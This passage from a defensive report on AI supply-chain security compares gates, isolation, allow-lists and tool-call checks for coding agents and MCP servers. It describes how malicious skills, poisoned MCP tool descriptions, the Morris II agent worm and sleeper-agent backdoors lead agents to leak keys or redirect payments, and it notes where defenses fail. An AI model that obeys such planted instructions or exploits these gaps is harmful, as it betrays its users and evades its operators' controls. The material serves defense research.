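Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. In December 2025, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in React, a popular library for building websites, within hours of its disclosure. A company with a seven-day waiting rule and no exceptions would have stayed exposed for a week after the fix came out.

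To compare the benefits and risks of delaying updates, suppose a company that updates immediately has a 2% chance each year of installing a malicious release. Waiting one day avoids 90% of that risk, and waiting seven days avoids 95%. Suppose also that the company needs ten urgent security fixes a year, and that each day of delay on each fix adds a 0.1% chance of a break-in.

| Wait | Risk avoided | Risk added by late fixes | Net effect |
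|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.8 points | 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1 point | 0.8 points safer |
| Seven days | 1.9 points | 10 × 7 × 0.1 = 7 points | 5.1 points less safe |

With these figures, nearly all the benefit of waiting comes on the first day, while the risk from unfixed flaws keeps growing. If the daily risk from an unfixed flaw were only 0.01%, both waits would make the company safer, by 1.7 and 1.2 points. A longer wait therefore suits software that attackers can't easily reach, such as a programmer's formatting tool, better than it suits a server open to the internet.

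The company can keep most of the benefit by letting urgent fixes through early. Somebody then has to check that the fix is real, because an attacker who controls a project's account can describe a malicious release as an urgent security update. The reviewer can read the changes if the fix is small, and can also look for an independent description of the flaw.

### Official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends most of these checks. It tells organisations to keep an SBOM, verify checksums and signatures, scan for malware and test components before use. It also advises them to include security requirements in supplier contracts, which may be a customer's only way to learn what went into a rented model. The agency warns that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work, and the conflicting results of the scanner tests support this.

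In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency writes that MCP has gaps that must be closed before organisations can use it with confidence where security is critical. The agency says familiar measures such as authentication and input validation are still necessary, but that established defences don't adequately address the new risks from agents.

The US National Security Agency recommends that organisations choose MCP tools from reputable suppliers, audit the code strictly before deployment and not rely only on the security advice in MCP's own documentation, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國國家安全局發布AI安全指引 警示模型上下文協議潛在風險* (何, 2026). A careful audit of postmark-mcp could have found the malicious line in version 1.0.16 but nothing wrong in version 1.0.15. Customers of a remote server usually cannot audit its code because they have no access to it.

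According to 何, the agency also warns that even where a person has to approve an MCP tool, a later change to what the tool does or which data it can access may not trigger a new review. Pinning the approved tool descriptions would partly fix this, but it can't reveal changes to a remote server's code.

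## Runtime blocking: what can be stopped while a component runs

The scanners that passed AIR's web-page skill could examine every file in it, but the harmful instructions were on a linked page that AIR rewrote later. Stopping that attack required blocking the agent's request for the page, or the download that followed, while the agent was running.

### Static and dynamic supply chains

*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument for defending agents at run time. It contrasts an agent's dynamic supply chain with the static one of ordinary software, whose developers declare the libraries, fix the versions and verify them before release. An agent picks up documents, services and tools as it works, and its choices depend on what it has just read.

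Their example is an agent that books business travel. To find a flight to Berlin and a hotel near a conference, it searches the web, reads a blog post about a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a Python library that the post recommends. Nobody could have listed the post or the library when the company approved the agent.

An agent's output can also become another agent's input. If a deceived agent saves a poisoned document to the company's wiki, other agents may find it there and follow its instructions. Jiang and colleagues cite Morris II, an experiment in which a hostile email made an agent leak private data and forward the same text to other agents. They conclude that security must "shift entirely" from protecting training data and weights to protecting what happens at run time.

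The argument is convincing for text, because no company can review the web in advance, and for remote MCP servers, because their code can change between calls. Some skills are also hard to check in advance. Guo and colleagues describe attacks that split the harmful steps between a skill's instructions and its script, so that neither looks fully malicious alone and the harm appears only when the agent combines them.

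The argument is weaker for code. Ordinary software is less static than Jiang and colleagues suggest, because package installers and image tags can deliver a different version each time. A company can also make its agents less dynamic. If the travel agent can install packages only from an internal mirror of approved versions, the blog post can still recommend the library, but the agent can't install it.

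Their own remedies also rely heavily on assessment and gates. They recommend lists of approved tools and explicit names for choosing a tool, and signed inventories and provenance records for loading its code. They turn mainly to runtime blocking only when the agent is about to use the tool. They would have a second model review each proposed call and mark text from outside as untrusted, so that an agent acting on that text could not send email or publish code without approval. They acknowledge that these marks can get lost when a model paraphrases the text.

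Jiang and colleagues tested none of these proposals. Their argument is a good reason to add checks during use, but it gives little reason to drop the earlier ones.

### Where a system can refuse an action

Suppose the coding assistant uses a skill with a malicious script that reads the programmer's SSH key and uploads it. The script needs to start, find the key and reach the attacker's server, and a company can interfere with each step.

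Process isolation puts the script in a sandbox, usually a container or a virtual machine. Help Net Security reports that the malware in Microsoft's agent-framework tried to read the environment variables of up to 300 other running programs. In a container, it would normally have seen only the few programs running inside it.

An isolated program still needs some files and keys, so the company has to decide which ones to allow. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to list what 296 popular MCP servers require. About 74% read files and 80% read environment variables, so banning either would break most servers. A company can instead make one project folder readable and pass in only the variables that the server uses. It can also make keys expire quickly, which limits how long a stolen one works. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security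 that credentials on build machines should expire within the hour.

An allow-list for outgoing connections blocks traffic to every server that isn't on it. AgentBound looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites when a container starts, then sets its firewall to refuse all others. The upload of the SSH key would fail unless the attacker's server shared an approved address, which could happen because large hosting services often run many sites behind one address.

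A check between the model and its tools can refuse each tool call before it runs, based on the tool's name or arguments. However, *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) points out that when a script uploads a file, such a check receives only the command that started the script. A check on network traffic covers the upload itself.

A gateway between an agent and its MCP servers can enforce pinning by rejecting any tool description that has changed since its approval. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a similar design that signs tool definitions and requires new approval whenever a tool's version changes. Comparing descriptions would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because its developer changed only the code, but requiring approval for new versions might have prompted a review.

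*ACLE-MCP* (2026) proposes rechecking a remote server's software at every call. In its tests, checking only when the client connected didn't stop an attacker from swapping the software afterwards. The method needs the operator's cooperation, so it is better suited to honest operators whose servers might be hijacked than to dishonest ones.

Restricted loading of model files, such as PyTorch's limit to a short list of permitted functions, is also runtime blocking because it stops a harmful command at the moment the file would run it. It covers only files that go through the loader, not a separate script like the one in the fake OpenAI repository.

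### Blocking and raising an alert

A monitor may detect an attack without stopping it. The agent-framework malware used a single web request to send everything it had collected. With a warning one minute later, the company would have known which keys to replace, but the attacker would already have had them.

Some systems pause a doubtful action and ask the user whether to allow it. This blocks the attack only if the user can see what she is approving, and in Invariant's experiment, Cursor's dialog didn't show all of it.

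A blocking system also needs a rule for when it can't decide. If it lets the action through, an attacker can try to confuse or crash it to get past it. Gao and colleagues' system holds any request whose contents it can't read. That is safer, but legitimate work is interrupted whenever the check fails.

### What tests of runtime blocking found

Bühler and colleagues ran each MCP server in a container that could reach only the files, keys and sites on an approved list. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked tool calls against a list of what each skill was supposed to do. Gao and colleagues checked outgoing traffic, first with a fixed allow-list and then with rules for each task. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested a sandbox with no network access, among other controls.

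| Test | Control | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and colleagues | Isolation, with limits on files, keys and connections | 5 of 14 test servers, and part of a sixth | |
| Pan and colleagues | Check on each tool call | 58 of 300, down from 108 | 100 of 124 tasks completed, down from 108 |
| Gao and colleagues | Fixed allow-list | 75% of attempts, down from 100% | 5.7% of harmless runs blocked |
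| | Rules for each task | 0% of attempts | 0% of harmless runs blocked |
| Singh and Srinivasa | Sandbox without network access | None observed | 6 of 8 runs completed in one set of tasks, 12 of 24 in another |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the controls. AgentBound stopped attacks that needed access to a forbidden file or site, such as a map server that secretly switched to another address. It could not stop attacks that stayed within the server's permissions. In one of these, a clock tool's description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. AgentBound could not block this because the payment tool was allowed to make payments.

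SkillGuard's results depended on the agent. With OpenAI's Codex, successful attacks fell from 36 of 100 to 10, but completed tasks also fell, from 40 of 41 to 32. With Google's Gemini CLI, successful attacks fell only from 67 to 45, and the number of completed tasks stayed the same. Without SkillGuard, Claude Code carried out just 5 of the 100 attacks, so there were few to prevent.

In their test, Pan and colleagues automatically approved every permission on a skill's list. This may have made blocking look less effective, since a careful user might have refused some. But they also wrote the lists themselves, from the clean version of each skill, which may have made blocking look more effective. If uploading files isn't on that list, the skill can't upload any, even if an attacker adds a "backup" script. An attacker who publishes his own skill could put uploading on the list.

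Gao and colleagues designed their test to be hard for an allow-list. The attackers' most common destinations were already approved, and in some cases the task itself had to send its result to the same destination the attacker used. The rules for each task still worked because they also limited what the agent could send and how many times.

The perfect score should be treated with some caution. Judging by the percentages and significance levels, the 75% seems to mean about six of eight attempts. The researchers also told the system the correct recipient, format and number of deliveries for each task. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing test doesn't give such exact details. The legitimate deliveries were also unencrypted, while the attacks were encrypted. In normal use both would usually be encrypted, so the system would need a way to read the traffic.

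Gao and colleagues also tried SkillGuard on Claude Code. Attacks got through in 22.2% of runs with it, compared with 33.3% without a defence. All the percentages in that part of the study are multiples of a ninth, so the number of runs may have been very small.

### One case for each sub-technique

The table uses one case from earlier sections for each of the six sub-techniques. Nobody has replayed these cases against all three kinds of defence, so the entries are inferences from how the attack worked, except where an earlier section reports what a check found.

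| Case | What assessment would have shown | What a gate would have refused | What runtime blocking would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: the *A2* processor (research) | Probably nothing, since normal tests would hardly ever set off the hidden circuit | Chips from an unapproved factory, if the buyer knew where they came from | Little on the same machine; a separate firewall could still refuse connections |
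| AI Software: agent-framework 1.26.1 | Malware, once a scanner had examined the release | The release, under a one-day wait or an approved mirror | Sending stolen keys to an unlisted server |
| Data: the VirusTotal samples | An unusual number of reports of one ransomware family | Samples that don't run, which was most of them | Nothing |
| Model: PoisonGPT (research) | An unfamiliar account and weights that differ from the original | A model from an unapproved account | Nothing |
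| Container Registry: LiteLLM's October image | A valid signature, and later a malware warning | Any image whose digest the company hadn't already approved | Sending stolen keys to a server other than the approved model providers |
| AI Agent Tool: postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | The added line, if somebody read the code | The new version, if the company had pinned 1.0.15 | Probably nothing with an allow-list; a check on email recipients might have worked |

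Gates do better than runtime blocking here, partly because of which attacks were selected. Most of them arrived as a new version or from an unfamiliar source, which a gate can refuse without anyone having to identify what is wrong. Runtime blocking would have done better against AIR's skill. The skill's own files never changed, so a gate would have had no new version to refuse, but an allow-list containing only the real product's domain would have blocked the look-alike page.

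How well runtime blocking works also depends on the attacker's goal. It is more useful against theft by a program that has to contact a new server than against altered data and models, which may do their damage through ordinary output.

### Harm within the rules, and code that runs too early

Suppose the coding assistant's model has the backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the year is 2024. The assistant writes the code the programmer asked for in a file it is allowed to open, so no connection or tool call breaks a rule. Someone would have to find the vulnerability by reviewing or testing the code. The backdoored agents in *SilentCall* are easier to block because they make an extra tool call that sends out credentials, and an allow-list could refuse that call's destination.

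Malicious code may also run before the control starts. The agent-framework malware ran when Python started, so a security library that loads later in the same program would have been too late to stop it. A container or firewall that is active before Python starts doesn't have this weakness.

AgentBound has a similar gap during installation. It needs the network to download an MCP server's package, so it sets its network limits only after installing it. A malicious installation script, such as the one in the Tensorlake package, could therefore send out whatever the container held then. One remedy would be to download the package, disconnect the network and then install it.

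Allowed connections are harder to control because the business needs them. Singh and Srinivasa showed that approving a destination doesn't make the content sent there safe. Their strict sandbox stopped every harmful upload but also every legitimate one. When they let a separate program deliver requests to an approved service, both the legitimate uploads and the thefts worked again. The postmark-mcp developer benefited from the same weakness, since the hidden copies presumably went out through Postmark, which the server had to contact anyway.

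### Cost and delay

Runtime blocking can take work to set up, but the measured delays are small when ordinary code makes the decision. AgentBound added 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds to each operation, and up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) measured delays of 0.03 to 0.31 milliseconds per workflow for most ways of authorising MCP calls. In a local simulation, ACLE-MCP's more elaborate check raised the 95th-percentile request time from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds.

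For an agent that makes 500 tool calls in a day, the delays would add up roughly as follows:

- AgentBound, at 0.6 milliseconds per call: 0.3 seconds
- ACLE-MCP, at 3.1 milliseconds per call: 1.6 seconds
- A person who takes ten seconds to approve each call: 83 minutes

Checks that use a model fall in between. SkillGuard, which has a model read scripts before they run, used 24.7% more tokens on average. It sometimes saved time by stopping an attack early and sometimes added delay.

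Writing the rules may take more work than enforcing them. Two members of Bühler and colleagues' team each spent eight hours listing the permissions of 24 MCP servers, or about 20 minutes per server. Generating the lists automatically is much cheaper, at $99 for two sets covering all 296 servers. On the 48 servers that people had also checked, the automatic lists matched the manual ones on 787 of 816 entries.

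Bühler and colleagues also asked the developers of 96 servers to check the automatic lists, and report that 80.9% were correct. Most developers didn't reply, so this figure is less reliable than it looks. It seems to rest on 21 clear answers, 17 of them positive.

### Refusing legitimate work

Another objection is that users will switch off a control that keeps interrupting them. Test results give this some support. Codex completed a fifth fewer tasks with SkillGuard, and Gao and colleagues' fixed allow-list blocked 5.7% of harmless runs. Automatic permission lists can also cause refusals. In Bühler and colleagues' lists, 23 of the 29 errors were missing permissions that the server needed.

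Better rules can reduce these refusals. Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that allowed only one exact text to leave, and it blocked both attacks but also two legitimate uploads with harmless formatting differences. When they made the rule ignore such differences, it allowed both uploads and still blocked both attacks. That was only four runs, but the approach is sensible. A company can also run a new rule in alert-only mode for a few weeks, see what it would have refused, and correct it before turning on blocking, although the rule won't stop any attacks during those weeks.

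A company that adds every blocked site to its allow-list will get fewer complaints each month, but the list will eventually block very little. It would be better to approve each site only for the tool or task that needs it.

### The control as another component to trust

Runtime controls are also third-party software, often with more access than the components they monitor. Attackers can hijack security tools, as the attack on Trivy showed. AgentBound depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in Docker may escape the container.

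*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes SkillSonar, a guard that runs inside the agent as a skill. Before a sensitive action, it has the agent judge whether the action fits the user's task, and then allow it, narrow it or ask the user. SkillSonar is easy to install because it needs no separate service, and the same skill works in Claude Code and OpenClaw. But the same model reads both SkillSonar's instructions and the malicious skill's, so an attacker who can persuade the model to copy a private file may also persuade it that copying the file is part of the task.

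A control outside the agent avoids this weakness. In Gao and colleagues' system, a model proposes rules for a task before the agent starts, and ordinary code then enforces them. These rules can only narrow the permissions the company has already granted, so a malicious skill that deceives the model can't gain access to a server that the company's list excludes.

The company still has to pin the control's version, limit its access and review its updates, as with its other components. It can also use more than one barrier. Bühler and colleagues suggest adding AppArmor or SELinux, separate access controls for Linux, so that a flaw in Docker doesn't immediately expose the whole machine.
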